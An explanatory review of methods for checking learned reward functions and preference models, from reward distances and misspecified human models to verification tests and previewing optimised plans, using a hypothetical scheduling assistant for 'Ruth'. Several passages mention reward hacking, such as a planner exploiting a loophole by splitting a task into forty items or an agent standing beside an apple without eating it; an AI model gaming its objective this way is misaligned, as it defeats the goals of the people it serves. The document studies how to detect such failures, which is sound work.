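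The experiments are better evidence. Nyanhongo and colleagues had a simple classifier identify which agent a reward function belonged to by finding the most similar reward functions it had already seen, with similarity measured by SRRD, EPIC or DARD. They tested four kinds of reward function in each of seven settings, including video games, robot recordings and hospital records. SRRD was significantly more accurate than EPIC in 22 of the 28 cases and than DARD in 24. In one case from a simulated drone battle, SRRD was right 78% of the time, compared with 64% for EPIC and 65% for DARD. On the hospital records, no method was right more than 64% of the time.

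SRRD and DARD take more computation than EPIC. If you compare 1,000 transitions and average over 1,000 state-action pairs, EPIC takes on the order of a million steps and the other two a billion. Nyanhongo and colleagues left STARC out of their experiments because it needs the value function V, and they argue that computing V can take about as much work as training a policy, which these distances were meant to avoid. Skalse and colleagues think it takes little computation, because the policy behind V stays fixed and can be as simple as acting at random. Which view is right probably depends on how much computation it takes to simulate the environment.

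### What to compare with when the true objective is unknown

Nearly all of these experiments measured the distance from a reward function that the researchers already knew. Gleave and colleagues acknowledge that this is rarely possible outside benchmarks. Ruth has no known reward function to use as R₁.

The developers can still compare two models that learned about Ruth in different ways, such as one from her comparisons of weeks and one from her calendar. These distances obey the triangle inequality, so the distance between the two models is at most the sum of their distances from her true reward function, assuming she has one. If the models are 0.4 apart, at least one of them is 0.2 or more from the true function. The developers can therefore detect an error without knowing the true function, but they can't tell from this distance which model is wrong.

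Agreement between the models is weaker evidence. Gleave and colleagues suggest grouping models trained with different methods or data, and trusting the larger groups more because several methods produced a similar result. This works if the methods make different mistakes. But both of Ruth's models would learn from the invitations she accepted out of embarrassment, so they could match perfectly while both overestimating how much she likes going out.

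Developers can also test a learning method on simulated people. They write down a reward function, simulate the choices of someone who has it, train a preference model on those choices and measure how far the learned reward function is from the original. The learned reward functions in the maze came from data of this kind. Developers could also simulate a Ruth who says yes when she would rather say no, and measure how far this shifts the learned objective. Theorems about how sensitive reward learning is to a wrong human model use the same distances. These tests show whether the method can recover the values of people who choose as the simulation assumes, but somebody still has to check whether Ruth chooses that way.

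The distance can also measure how much a preference model has changed between versions. Retraining can shift and stretch all of a model's scores without changing what it recommends, so developers learn little from comparing raw scores from January and June. If they have checked January's model thoroughly and June's is very close to it, the regret bounds limit how much worse the new plans can be, as scored by January's model. The comparison should include weeks that each version's planner proposes, because a new Mirage would most likely appear among them. If the distance is large, the developers know that the objective has changed, but not whether the cause is Ruth's preferences, the data or the training procedure.

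## Can records of human behaviour show that a preference model is right?

Developers who test a learning method on a simulated Ruth know how she chooses, because they wrote the rule she follows. They have only records of what the real Ruth did, and to infer her values from these they need a model of how people's values lead to their choices, such as Boltzmann rationality. In *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification*, Steinhardt calls a model well-specified if some setting of its parameters matches the true process, and misspecified otherwise.

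More data cures overfitting, in which a model fits the noise because it has too little data, but it doesn't cure misspecification. Suppose that n evenings out in a week are worth 4n − n² to Ruth, so two are best, and the developers fit a straight line. Fitted to weeks with up to two evenings out, the line rises by 2 per evening. Fitted to weeks with two to four, it falls by 2. More weeks of the same kind wouldn't change either slope. In practice the developers can't plot the curve. Steinhardt also points out that calling a variable in a model "the utility function" doesn't make it one.

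### Alice, the dull days and Bob

Steinhardt and Evans describe an observer who wants to know how much Alice cares about finishing a tedious task, such as writing a paper. She has nine days and does the work on the last one. Doing the work lowers her utility by 1, and finishing raises it by R minus a tiny penalty for each day of delay. A fully rational person would do the task on the first day or never.

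They ran Bayesian inference with two models of human behaviour. One assumes that Alice chooses optimally, apart from random noise of unknown size. After she has waited six days, this model gives a very high probability that R is less than the cost of the work, which would mean that she doesn't care about the task. When she finishes on the ninth day, the estimate of R returns to roughly where it started, because the model now explains her whole record as noise.

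The other model also allows for hyperbolic discounting, which divides any effort or reward d days away by 1 + kd. With k = 1, work that takes 1 unit of effort today seems to take only 0.5 if Alice leaves it until tomorrow, while a reward several weeks away looks almost the same either way. She faces the same comparison tomorrow, so this model never assigns a high probability to her not caring. An assistant that used the first model might clear the task from her calendar on day six. If she then missed the deadline, that would look like evidence that the assistant was right.

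In their next example, someone does a boring task for 99 days to achieve an important goal on day 100. The theory that she enjoys boring tasks predicts 99% of her actions. The true theory could predict all of them, but if a small error about her plan makes it wrong on two days, it scores only 98%. Scoring by likelihood helps only a little. If the wrong theory assigns a 99% probability each day to her doing a boring task, its total penalty (negative log-likelihood) is about 5.6. The true theory does worse than that if it typically assigns a probability below 94.5% to what she does.

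Steinhardt and Evans accept as reasonable the objection that somebody who understands her goal can also predict which boring tasks she will choose and how she will do them. But they point out that simple models of word sequences used to predict text better than models built on grammar. The type of data also matters, because companies tend to have short records of many people, and only one of the 87 possible fortnights in this person's record includes day 100. A better test is to offer her a short cut to the goal, because the wrong theory predicts that she will carry on with the boring task.

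Steinhardt and Evans's third case is Bob, a long-term smoker who would continue even if a fully effective treatment existed. He may be in denial about the risks, or he may think he would start again anyway. The theory that he values smoking predicts what he does with and without the treatment, and in many other situations that a tester could set up, but it may still be false. Steinhardt and Evans would expect a good assistant not to offer him cigarettes at random moments, and they don't consider this paternalism, because he may not value smoking. People judge such cases from their experience of addiction, and that insight is hard to turn into a formal assumption.

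### Why simplicity doesn't separate values from biases

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that the difficulty is general. Their argument has five steps:

1. Behaviour comes from a reward function and a decision rule, which turns the reward function into a policy. The decision rule contains all of a person's reasoning, biases and mistakes.
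2. Records can reveal at most the policy, that is, what the person would do in every state.
3. For any policy and any reward function, some decision rule connects the two. For example, a rule can ignore the reward function and always produce that policy.
4. The policy alone therefore rules out no reward function.
5. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't help, because some absurd explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be.

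The second step assumes more complete records than any observer will ever have. Suppose Ruth always accepts dinners with friends and always declines dinners with colleagues. Each row of the table explains these choices perfectly.

| What Ruth values | How she decides | What a planner would do for her |
|---|---|---|
| Friends' dinners over colleagues' | Picks what she values more | Book friends' dinners |
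| Colleagues' dinners over friends' | Picks what she values less | Book colleagues' dinners |
| Nothing | Accepts friends, declines colleagues | Anything |
| Doing whatever she in fact does | Picks what she values more | Copy her |

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the reward function and the decision rule together. Anyone with such a program can compute Ruth's policy from it, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. The programs for the last two rows add only a line or two to that policy program, so they are close to the minimum length. The second row reverses both the reward function and the decision rule of the first, so its program is about as long.

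Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the sensible explanation is longer than the absurd ones, because it must specify how strong each bias is in each situation. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. This argument is only a conjecture, but if it is false, the sensible explanation merely ties with the absurd ones, and the reversed Ruth is still a rival. A better objection is that program length depends on the programming language. In a contrived language, the sensible explanation could be a single character. They therefore limit their claim to languages in which simple operations, such as reversing a sign, have short programs.

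### Do modest assumptions solve the problem?

People judge each other's wishes and mistakes every day and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share what they call normative assumptions, which don't come from observation alone. They hope that a few of these, with enough data, would be sufficient to infer people's preferences.

We need three assumptions to rule out the alternatives in the table. The first is that people usually pick what they value more when they choose between familiar things, which rules out the reversed Ruth. To rule out the third row, we must assume that she values some evenings more than others, and to rule out the fourth, that her values concern things like company and rest rather than the act of choosing what she chooses. *Finding Goals in the World Model* uses another assumption of this kind. Its rule favours goals that a person pursues competently,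 so it does not favour the reversed Ruth, who picks what she values less.

Few people would dispute these assumptions, but they don't settle whether Ruth accepts invitations because she enjoys company or because she can't face declining, though her stated reasons might. Suppose the two theories start out equally likely and she complains after each of three evenings out. If she complains after 60% of the evenings she would rather have skipped and 20% of those she wanted, the complaints make the second theory 27 times as likely as the first. If she complains after 40% of evenings of either kind, the complaints favour neither theory. The developers need these percentages to interpret her complaints, but a record of which invitations she accepted doesn't contain them.

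What people say about their own rationality also varies. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which people disagreed about the rational choice between certain gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. The order of the questions can also change how someone assesses their own values. Steinhardt and Evans mention that choices are more robust evidence when people have taken time, consulted experts or tried out the options. Relying on these choices still assumes that careful decisions are closer to a person's values, but many people would accept that. So the reply largely works, because modest assumptions rule out the absurd theories and make some of the others less likely. Developers need to state these assumptions openly, though, because a good fit to the records doesn't confirm them.

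### Which errors the standard models tolerate

Most researchers in inverse reinforcement learning assume the decision rule rather than try to learn it. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors in that assumption are harmless. They suppose unlimited data and an algorithm that finds a reward function which, under its assumed human model, produces exactly the observed policy. The table shows when the learned reward function is guaranteed to be as good as the true one.

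| Assumed human model | Errors that preserve the ranking of all policies | Errors that preserve the best policies |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal: takes only the best actions | None | None |
| Boltzmann-rational: better actions are more likely | A wrong β | Any real behaviour in which every action is possible and the best ones are the most likely |
| Maximum causal entropy: maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness | A wrong weight on the bonus | No simple description |

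The developers have a good reason to prefer the Boltzmann model to the assumption of perfect choice, because they will still learn the right ranking if Ruth is less consistent than they think. But none of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or a wrong model of what her actions lead to.

Suppose Ruth can go straight home after work or go to the gym first. A workout is worth −0.5 to her and nothing else matters, so she goes straight home on 62% of days. Her discount factor is 0.9, but the developers assume 0.8. Under that assumption, her record fits both the true reward function and one in which the workout is worth −8.5 and the journey home afterwards is worth 10, because −8.5 + 0.8 × 10 is also −0.5. If the algorithm learns the second function and the developers later correct the discount factor to 0.9, the gym is worth −8.5 + 0.9 × 10 = 0.5, and the planner books it every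 day.

A planner that kept using 0.8 and faced only situations from the records would still make Ruth's usual choices. But developers who wanted only to reproduce those choices wouldn't need a reward function, because they could copy her behaviour.

A wrong world model has a similar effect. Suppose Ruth takes a bus that she believes is on time half the time. The ride may be worth 1 to her whether or not it is late, or it may be worth 5 on time and −3 late. Given her belief, the expected value of the ride is 1 under both theories. If the bus is really on time only 20% of the time, the expected value under the second theory is −1.4, so she should take the bus under the first theory but not under the second.

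A nearly correct discount factor does not guarantee a nearly correct reward function, although Skalse and Abate presumed in 2023 that it would give one. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measure the error in the reward function with a STARC distance, scaled so that 0 means the same ranking of policies and 1 means the opposite ranking. Almost all pairs of reward functions are about 0.5 apart. They prove that if the discount factor or the transition model is even slightly wrong, no guarantee better than 0.5 is possible, except in environments where actions make no difference.

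Small errors in the observed policy can lead to even larger errors in the learned reward function, with distances arbitrarily close to 1. If an evening out is worth 0.001 more to Ruth than an evening in, she accepts 50.025% of invitations, and if it is worth 0.001 less, she accepts 49.975%. Telling these two preferences apart would take millions of choices. Confusing them would make almost no difference to her, but excluding tiny reward functions doesn't restore the guarantee, because a reward function can contain large numbers that cancel out over a plan and leave only a tiny preference.

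These are worst-case results, so a single bad pair of reward functions can break a guarantee. With an assumed discount factor of 0.89, reversing the gym decision requires a workout worth −89.5 and a journey home worth 100. Developers might reasonably consider these values implausible. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the candidate reward functions could avoid some of the negative results, as long as the true reward function remains a candidate.

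In practice, the discount factor is likely to be wrong. Estimates of how fast people discount the future vary widely. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also cite extensive evidence that people discount hyperbolically, in which case no single discount factor describes them. They left open whether similar theorems hold for hyperbolic discounting.

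### A more hopeful result

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) also begin with a negative result in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. For any task with continuous actions, any set of records and any assumed human model, they can construct a true human model that is arbitrarily close to the assumed one but leads to a very large error in the inferred reward. The true model describes a person who especially favours the exact actions recorded. For example, a driver would have to prefer turning the wheel by 12.31 degrees over 12.30 or 12.32, for no reason except that 12.31 is in the data. Hong and colleagues think this is unlikely in practice.

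They then prove a positive result under two assumptions. One is that a single set of reward parameters θ fits the person's behaviour best. The other is strong log-concavity, which means that the log-probability of every action, plotted against θ, curves downwards everywhere by at least some amount c > 0. The inferred parameters θ̃ then satisfy

average of ‖θ̃ − θ⋆‖² ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence between the true and assumed human models

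The average on the right covers only states that the person visits, and it compares the models only at the true parameters θ⋆. Suppose Ruth accepts 73% of invitations and the assumed model predicts 70% given her true preferences. The divergence is then about 0.002, and with c = 0.2 the average squared error is at most 0.02. Halving the divergence would halve this limit, so under these assumptions any improvement in the human model lowers the limit on the error.

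The gym example shows why the two groups reach different conclusions. Moving from the true reward function to the one with −8.5 and 10 leaves every predicted probability unchanged. The curve is flat in that direction, so no positive c exists and the theorem of Hong and colleagues doesn't apply. Skalse and Abate's counterexamples for the discount factor and the transition model involve the same kind of ambiguity. Hong and colleagues set it aside as a separate problem. Skalse and Abate reply that most real cases have it, and that the distance between parameters is a poor measure anyway, since reward functions with similar parameters can rank policies in opposite orders.

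Log-concavity seems natural in simple cases. If someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, raising the reward for chocolate shouldn't make them switch to vanilla. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation task in which it fails, but they report that it holds for many natural biases. In their experiments with grid worlds, a moon-landing game and recordings of real people, small errors in the human model did not lead to large errors in the reward. The theorems are compatible, and a developer can check which applies by training the preference model several times from different starting points. If the versions fit equally well but recommend different plans, the developer can't rely on the theorem that assumes log-concavity.

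Large errors in the human model are a more practical worry. *Human irrationality* (2021) compares reward inference that uses the correct type of bias with inference that always assumes Boltzmann rationality, in random environments and a driving simulation. Assuming the wrong model harmed inference far more than the biases themselves did, and some biases made inference easier. One simulated person, who looked at most four steps ahead, walked to a nearby reward without noticing another further away. Under the Boltzmann model, this was evidence that the nearby reward was worth at least nearly as much as the distant one.

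Developers could try to learn the biases from data as well. According to Hong and colleagues, Shah and others tried this in 2019 using behaviour on several similar tasks, and found it difficult without prior knowledge of the biases. One would expect this difficulty from Armstrong and Mindermann's argument.

### Do people compare outcomes or decisions?

Interpreting comparisons also requires a model of how people choose. The usual assumption is that people prefer the clip or week with the higher total reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of Human Preference for Learning Reward Functions*, propose that people instead prefer the one with less regret.

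Suppose Ruth was ill one week, and the assistant arranged the best week possible, with a total reward of 3. Another week she was on holiday, and poor planning gave her a total reward of 6 when she could have had 10. If she compares the weeks by total reward, she prefers the ill week with a probability of 5%. If she compares them by regret, which is 0 for the ill week and 4 for the holiday, she prefers the ill week with a probability of 98%. If she answers by regret but the developers assume she answers by total reward, the preference model will learn that being ill is better than a holiday.

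Knox and colleagues collected comparisons from people in a simulated delivery task. Regret predicted people's choices better than total reward did, and the reward functions learned under the regret model led to better policies. The researchers also proved that unlimited comparisons made by regret would identify a reward function equivalent to the true one, while comparisons made by total reward may not. One task can't establish how people judge whole weeks. A person must also have some idea of the best alternative to judge by regret.

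In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tested whether they could bring people's answers closer to a chosen model. In three studies, they showed people the relevant totals or regrets, trained them to follow the model, or reworded the question. All three approaches had significant effects. Ruth's developers couldn't show her the true totals, because these come from the reward function they are trying to learn, but they could ask "Which week was better for you?" rather than "Which week did the assistant plan better?" The results also mean that records of comparisons are hard to interpret without knowing what question people thought they were answering.

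### What further records can reveal

Steinhardt proposes judging a model by its predictions in many different situations, including ones that someone would have to create. The model then has to get right every feature of Ruth's preferences that would change what she does in any of those situations. Under the false theory of the gym, she values the journey home afterwards at 10. If she could have the same journey without the workout, that theory predicts she would almost always take it, while the true one predicts a 50% chance. A single refusal would be strong evidence against the false theory. Skalse and Abate mention a similar theoretical result by Cao and others (2021), who showed that combining records from several environments reduces the ambiguity in a reward function.

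Developers could catch the mistake about Alice by watching her do more tasks. A person who tossed a coin each day to decide whether to work would wait eight days and work on the ninth in only one task out of 512. If Alice follows that pattern in three tasks in a row, noise is no longer a plausible explanation. The developers would still have to come up with procrastination as an alternative, because they can't tell from a bad fit what should replace the model.

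No such experiment can distinguish two theories that predict the same behaviour in every situation, as addiction and a love of smoking might in Bob's case. Ruth's acceptances can't show whether she enjoys company or can't face declining, but her other behaviour might. If she never arranges an evening out herself and looks relieved when one is cancelled, most people would conclude that she can't face declining, but they would be assuming that her relief means she didn't want to go.

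The developers can at least find out where the choice of theory matters by running the planner with each theory that fits the records. If every version moves the dentist appointment to Thursday, they can allow the change without knowing which theory is true. They will have to ask Ruth if one version books four dinners and another books none, because more records of accepted invitations won't help.

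## What can people check by questioning a learned objective?

Developers can ask Ruth about weeks she has never lived through, which her calendar doesn't record, but the results then depend on her answers. Some questions are so easy that almost nobody would get them wrong, while others require her to rank dozens of weeks or find the flaw in a finished plan.

### Sanity checks

The easiest questions are about outcomes on which everyone agrees. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) used such a question to test reward functions that researchers had written for self-driving cars. They compared the scores for a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination and a car that stays parked. Of the nine reward functions for which they could estimate both scores, seven scored the crash higher. One of the seven gives 1 point per metre of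 progress and subtracts 0.00002 points for a collision that does maximum damage. On a one-kilometre route, the crash earns about 501 points and the parked car earns 0.

The other two rank the trips correctly, but a planner also has to decide how much risk of a crash is worth taking. To find out what risk a reward function accepts, Knox and colleagues compare staying parked with a gamble in which the car arrives with probability p and otherwise crashes. The two options are equally good when

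G(parked) = p × G(arrive) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

where G is the total score of a trip. If a crash scores −10, staying parked −5 and arriving 10, then p is 0.25. A planner would set off whenever it expected to arrive more than one time in four.

One of the two reward functions that passed the first test was for turning at an intersection. It assigns −10.1 to a crash, −1 to staying put and 0.8 to arriving, so p = 9.1 / 10.9, or 0.83. Driving therefore scores at least as well as staying put even with a crash on about one trip in six. Each trip is only about 20 metres long, so that is one crash every 110 metres. The other function's threshold is about one crash per kilometre, which Knox and colleagues estimate is 2,000 times the crash rate of drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17. The intersection reward would need a crash penalty of about 180,000, instead of 10, to require even that standard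 of driving.

The final objective should reflect the risk that people accept, even though a huge penalty could cause a car that is still learning not to move. Knox and colleagues say developers can address this by starting with a policy that already drives fairly well, or by raising the penalty gradually during training.

The same calculation works for a preference model. Suppose Ruth's model gives 1.0 to her week as it stands, 1.3 to a well-rearranged week and 0.4 to a week in which she misses her daughter's school play. Then p = 0.6 / 0.9, or two thirds, so the planner would risk one missed play for every two successful rearrangements. Ruth might say that a hundred wouldn't be enough. A test on pairs of weeks would miss this error, because the model has all three in the right order. The Bradley-Terry model infers the gaps between scores from how consistently people choose, but the planner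 uses them to weigh risks, and nothing guarantees that they suit both purposes. (The missing zero and arbitrary unit do no harm here, because they cancel out of p.)

Knox and colleagues list eight checks. To look for a loophole, you take a plan that contains the suspicious behaviour, change it just enough to remove that behaviour, and see whether the score falls. Ruth's developers could compare two weeks that differ only in whether "do the tax return" is a single item or split into forty. Another check is to look for outcomes the reward function leaves out. A car rewarded only for progress may brake and accelerate harshly, because its objective doesn't include the passengers' comfort.

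*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no other comprehensive framework for validating driving rewards. According to the review, checking by hand whether a reward function encourages bad behaviour is impractical in a domain as complex as driving. It suggests starting from programs that automatically generate critical traffic scenarios.

A judge's mistake matters little when the objective is badly wrong. Knox and colleagues took their standard from accident statistics, and if it were ten times too strict, all nine reward functions would still fail. Ruth's idea of an acceptable risk may be just as rough, so her answer could expose a model that accepts one missed play in three but couldn't settle whether one in 200 is too many. The check for missing outcomes is less reliable because it finds only the outcomes somebody thinks of.

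### A short examination

A few well-chosen questions can sometimes establish more than that no gross error is present. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *Value Alignment Verification*, look for the shortest test that separates agents whose behaviour suits a person from those whose behaviour doesn't. They call a policy π ε-value aligned if

V*(s) − V^π(s) ≤ ε for every state s

Here V*(s) is the best return the person could expect from state s under her own reward function, and V^π(s) is the return she can expect from the agent's policy. The regret must therefore be at most ε wherever the agent starts.

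Brown and colleagues assume that rewards are weighted sums of features. For example, suppose Ruth's values depend on only two features, with a weight of 1 for each dinner with friends and −3 for each short night, and that she can have one of three weeks:

| Week | Dinners | Short nights | Value to Ruth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| B | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A model with weights w₁ and w₂ ranks A above B if 2w₁ > 3w₁ + w₂, which simplifies to w₂ < −w₁. It ranks A above C if w₁ > 0. On a graph of w₁ against w₂, each condition rules out half the plane, and the weights that satisfy both form a wedge. Brown and colleagues call this region the aligned reward polytope. In a longer task, each state has one condition for every pair of a best action and a worse one, and the features are the discounted totals expected after each action.

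The developers therefore need to ask the model only two questions, whether week A is better than week B and whether it is better than week C. If both answers are yes, the planner will always choose week A, even if the model's weights differ from Ruth's. Weights of 1 and −1.2 pass this test, for instance, while weights of zero rightly fail because a planner using them might pick any of the three weeks.

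Passing the test applies only to the options it covers. Suppose a fourth week, D, becomes possible, with four dinners and one short night. D is worth 1 to Ruth, but the model with weights of 1 and −1.2 scores it at 2.8 and A at 2, so the planner picks D and Ruth loses 1. A question comparing A with D adds the condition w₂ < −2w₁. Any model that meets this condition and has w₁ > 0 also ranks A above B, so the developers can drop the question about B and still have a two-question test. Brown and colleagues use linear programming to remove such redundant questions. If a regret of up to 1.5 is acceptable, the developers can instead keep the questions about B and C and omit the one about D, because A is only 1 better than D.

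In one experiment, an agent had to cross an island to a goal without stepping into the water. Two questions were enough to verify any rational agent: whether it would rather reach the goal than wander over more land, and whether it would rather cross land than water. In a driving simulation, the researchers had to learn the person's values from her answers before building the test from them. With a simulated person, the best tests classified every reward function correctly, and one of them needed only six of the 100 questions the person had answered. A test built from real people's answers in a pilot study was right 72% of the time.

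The guarantee depends on three assumptions. The agent must be rational, meaning that it always takes the best action under its own reward function. A planner that searches thoroughly comes fairly close to this. The reward function must be linear, meaning that it is a weighted sum of features, and the person and the agent must use the same features. Brown and colleagues point out that the features can be complicated and that a neural network can learn them, since the last layer of many networks is a weighted sum. But if Ruth cares whether she dreads an evening and the model has no feature for dread, no choice of weights can represent her values, and the guarantee no longer applies.

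A short test is also sensitive to the judge's mistakes. If Ruth accidentally says she prefers B to A, the test requires w₂ > −w₁, and a model with exactly her weights fails. If she answers each of six questions correctly 95% of the time, and her mistakes are independent, she gets all six right only 74% of the time. Asking each question three times and taking the majority answer raises this to 96%. Repetition doesn't help if she makes the same mistake every time, for example because she is embarrassed to admit she would rather stay at home.

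### Labelling imagined behaviour

A test built from known alternatives will miss a strange week that nobody thought of including. ReQueST, the method that Reddy and colleagues developed in 2019 to correct a reward model before deployment, uses search to find such cases. It generates four kinds of imagined behaviour for a person to label:

- Behaviour with the highest predicted reward can reveal reward hacking. For Ruth, it might be the week with forty to-do items.
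- Behaviour with the lowest predicted reward adds examples of danger, which ordinary data rarely contain.
- Behaviour on which several copies of the reward model disagree shows where a label would teach the model most.
- Behaviour unlike anything the person has labelled so far widens the coverage.

For each kind, the search maximises J(τ) + λ log p(τ), where τ is a sequence of states and actions, J measures how well τ fits the description, and p(τ) is the probability of τ under a model of realistic behaviour. Raising λ makes the examples more realistic but less extreme. The best value of λ depended on the task. In a simple navigation game, unrealistic jumps to distant places were essential. In a racing game, examples that broke the rules of the simulation were hard to interpret, and realistic ones worked better. Ruth could probably judge a week with nine dinners, but a week with fifty would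 only confuse her.

The navigation game shows how the method corrects an error. The first examples showed an agent moving up and to the right towards a goal, and the reward model extrapolated from them, predicting even higher rewards past the goal in the same direction. The search for high predicted rewards therefore produced positions in the far corner. Once these were labelled "neutral", the search produced positions inside the goal.

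In the test, the agent started in a different corner, near a trap. The reward model trained with ReQueST detected every unsafe position, and the agent never entered the trap. Agents trained with labels on behaviour from the original environment failed 75% of the time. Reddy and colleagues had designed the game so that ordinary behaviour in training would rarely reach the trap. When they tested the agents from the original starting point, ReQueST did no better than the alternatives and sometimes did worse. All the labels came from simulated users who applied the true reward function, so these experiments don't show how human error would affect the method.

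Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, tried it with real people. The agent had to collect apples in a simulated 3D arena without falling off the edge. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring the arena, and the researchers trained a world model on the recordings. One contractor then spent ten hours watching clips generated by this model and drawing a curve for each, rating how good every moment was from −1 to 1. The first 500 clips came from random actions. The researchers chose the next 200 by searching for clips with the highest and lowest predicted rewards.

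The resulting planner collected two of the three apples on average. The whole process, including data collection, caused 3 to 20 times fewer falls than a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Most of the remaining falls happened while the contractors were exploring, and Rahtz and colleagues hadn't tried very hard to prevent these. The more recent racing-car planner of Kazantzidis and colleagues takes a similar approach.

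One fault in the 3D experiment came from the instructions Rahtz and colleagues gave the contractor, which were to draw higher curves as the agent got closer to an apple. Under that reward, the best policy is to walk up to an apple and stand next to it without eating it. The researchers noticed this and added a bonus of 100 whenever the reward was high and then suddenly dropped, which usually meant that the apple had gone. Perfectly accurate labelling would not have prevented the problem, because the contractor had been asked to judge how close the agent was to an apple rather than whether it ate one.

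The effect of an accidental mistake depends on its direction. If Ruth labels a bad week as good, the model learns to give similar weeks high scores. The next search for high scores will probably show her one of them, giving her a chance to correct the mistake. If she labels a good week as bad, that search will avoid similar weeks. Only the other kinds of example might show her one, so the error is more likely to remain. She may never notice it, because the assistant won't suggest those weeks.

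The method also assumes people can judge what they see. Reddy and colleagues doubt this for long, complicated tasks such as running a public transport system or choosing a sequence of drug treatments. Even a correct label applies only to the outcome shown, which the world model may have predicted wrongly.

### Comparing whole rankings

Developers who have several candidate objectives may want a number that says how well each one agrees with a person. The trajectory alignment coefficient, proposed by Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, compares the person's ranking of a set of trajectories with the ranking by total reward. A trajectory is one complete run of a task, such as a whole drive or a whole week. The coefficient is

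σ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward function, and Y is the number tied only in the person's ranking. The result is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones.

People can also rank gambles. In an example from the paper, a successful drive scores 10, staying parked 0 and crashing −50. A gamble with a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of a crash is worth 9 − 5 = 4, so the reward function ranks it above staying parked. If a person would rather stay parked but agrees with the other rankings, five of the six pairs of outcomes match and σ = (5 − 1) / 6, or 0.67. Changing the score for a crash to −100 makes the gamble worth −1, which puts it below staying parked, so all six pairs match and σ rises to 1.

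The coefficient doesn't require a known true reward function, unlike the distances between reward functions in EPIC and STARC. Muslimani and colleagues prove that potential shaping leaves the coefficient unchanged over an infinite horizon, as long as the trajectories have the same distribution of starting states. They also tested it with 11 reinforcement learning practitioners, who chose between reward functions for a small test game. With the coefficient, participants chose reward functions that led to good policies 41% more often. Their mental workload was lower by a factor of 1.5, and 82% preferred having the coefficient.

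In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), people adjusted a reward function for the task of landing on a pad. Agents trained on those reward functions landed successfully 63% of the time if their designers had seen the coefficient and 20% of the time if they hadn't. The standard errors were 18 and 20 percentage points, so the size of the improvement is very uncertain. Designers who saw the coefficient also reported less effort and frustration.

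These studies show that the coefficient helps people design rewards, but a high value doesn't make an objective safe to optimise. When there are no ties, σ is twice the pairwise accuracy, minus 1, so it has the same weakness as held-out accuracy. If a model ranks 19 of 20 weeks in the same order as Ruth but puts her worst week at the top, it gets only 19 of the 190 pairs wrong, and σ is (171 − 19) / 190 = 0.8.

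A perfect model could also get a σ of about 0.8 if Ruth accidentally reversed one pair in ten, because it would disagree with her on those pairs. The developers can't tell from the coefficient alone which case they have. They could ask Ruth to repeat some comparisons a month later, to see how consistent she is, and look at where the disagreements fall. Disagreements about the week the model ranks first are much more worrying than a few swaps in the middle of the ranking. The method also assumes that her answers never form a cycle, which accidental reversals can easily cause. The developers wouldn't notice a consistent error in her answers, because a model that reproduced it would score 1.

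### Previewing the result of optimisation

The most direct check is to ask Ruth whether she likes the plan that the objective leads to. Her developers can run the search on the world model without carrying out the result, and show her the highest-scoring weeks. These are the cases where an overestimated score would matter most.

Researchers already do something similar when they design rewards. Knox and colleagues learned how eight of the driving rewards were designed. In every case, the designers had trained a policy, looked at its behaviour and adjusted the reward until they were satisfied. Tuning a reward this way can fit it to one algorithm and one length of training. If the final system trains for longer or searches more widely, it may find a loophole that the trial run missed. Ruth's developers should therefore give the trial search at least as much computing power as the assistant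 will have, and repeat the trial if they upgrade the assistant.

Trial optimisation is expensive if developers use the objective to train a language model, because every trial requires a training run. Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026), in *PoEM*, predict the trained policy from policies that developers have already trained on other rewards. With the KL penalty described earlier, the best policy is proportional to π_ref(x) × e^(R(x)/λ). If the new reward is a weighted sum of old rewards, the factors multiply, so the new policy is

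π(x) ∝ π_ref(x) × (π₁(x)/π_ref(x))^α₁ × (π₂(x)/π_ref(x))^α₂ × …

where π₁ and π₂ are the existing policies and α₁ and α₂ are the weights. Suppose a starting policy proposes a quiet week and a busy one equally often. A policy trained to protect Ruth's sleep proposes the quiet week 80% of the time, and one trained to fill her social life proposes it 40% of the time. For a reward that is half of each, the formula gives the quiet week a probability of 62%.

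Hamidieh and colleagues estimate the weights by regression. They score a small set of sample outputs under the new reward and find the combination of existing policies that best accounts for the scores. A coverage score then measures how much of the variation the combination explains on outputs left out of the regression. This can work even if the new reward isn't a sum of the old ones, because the trained policies differed in fewer ways than their rewards did.

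The main tests of the method used a language model with 0.6 billion parameters. On mathematics problems, with rewards that combined correctness and length, the predicted policy's accuracy was within 1.3 percentage points of the trained policy's, and its average answer length within 15 tokens. For new rewards that weren't combinations of the old ones, a prediction counted as a failure if it recovered less than half of the gain in reward and was no closer to the trained policy than the starting policy was. Of the 23 predictions with good coverage, 3 failed, compared with 15 of the 27 with poor coverage.

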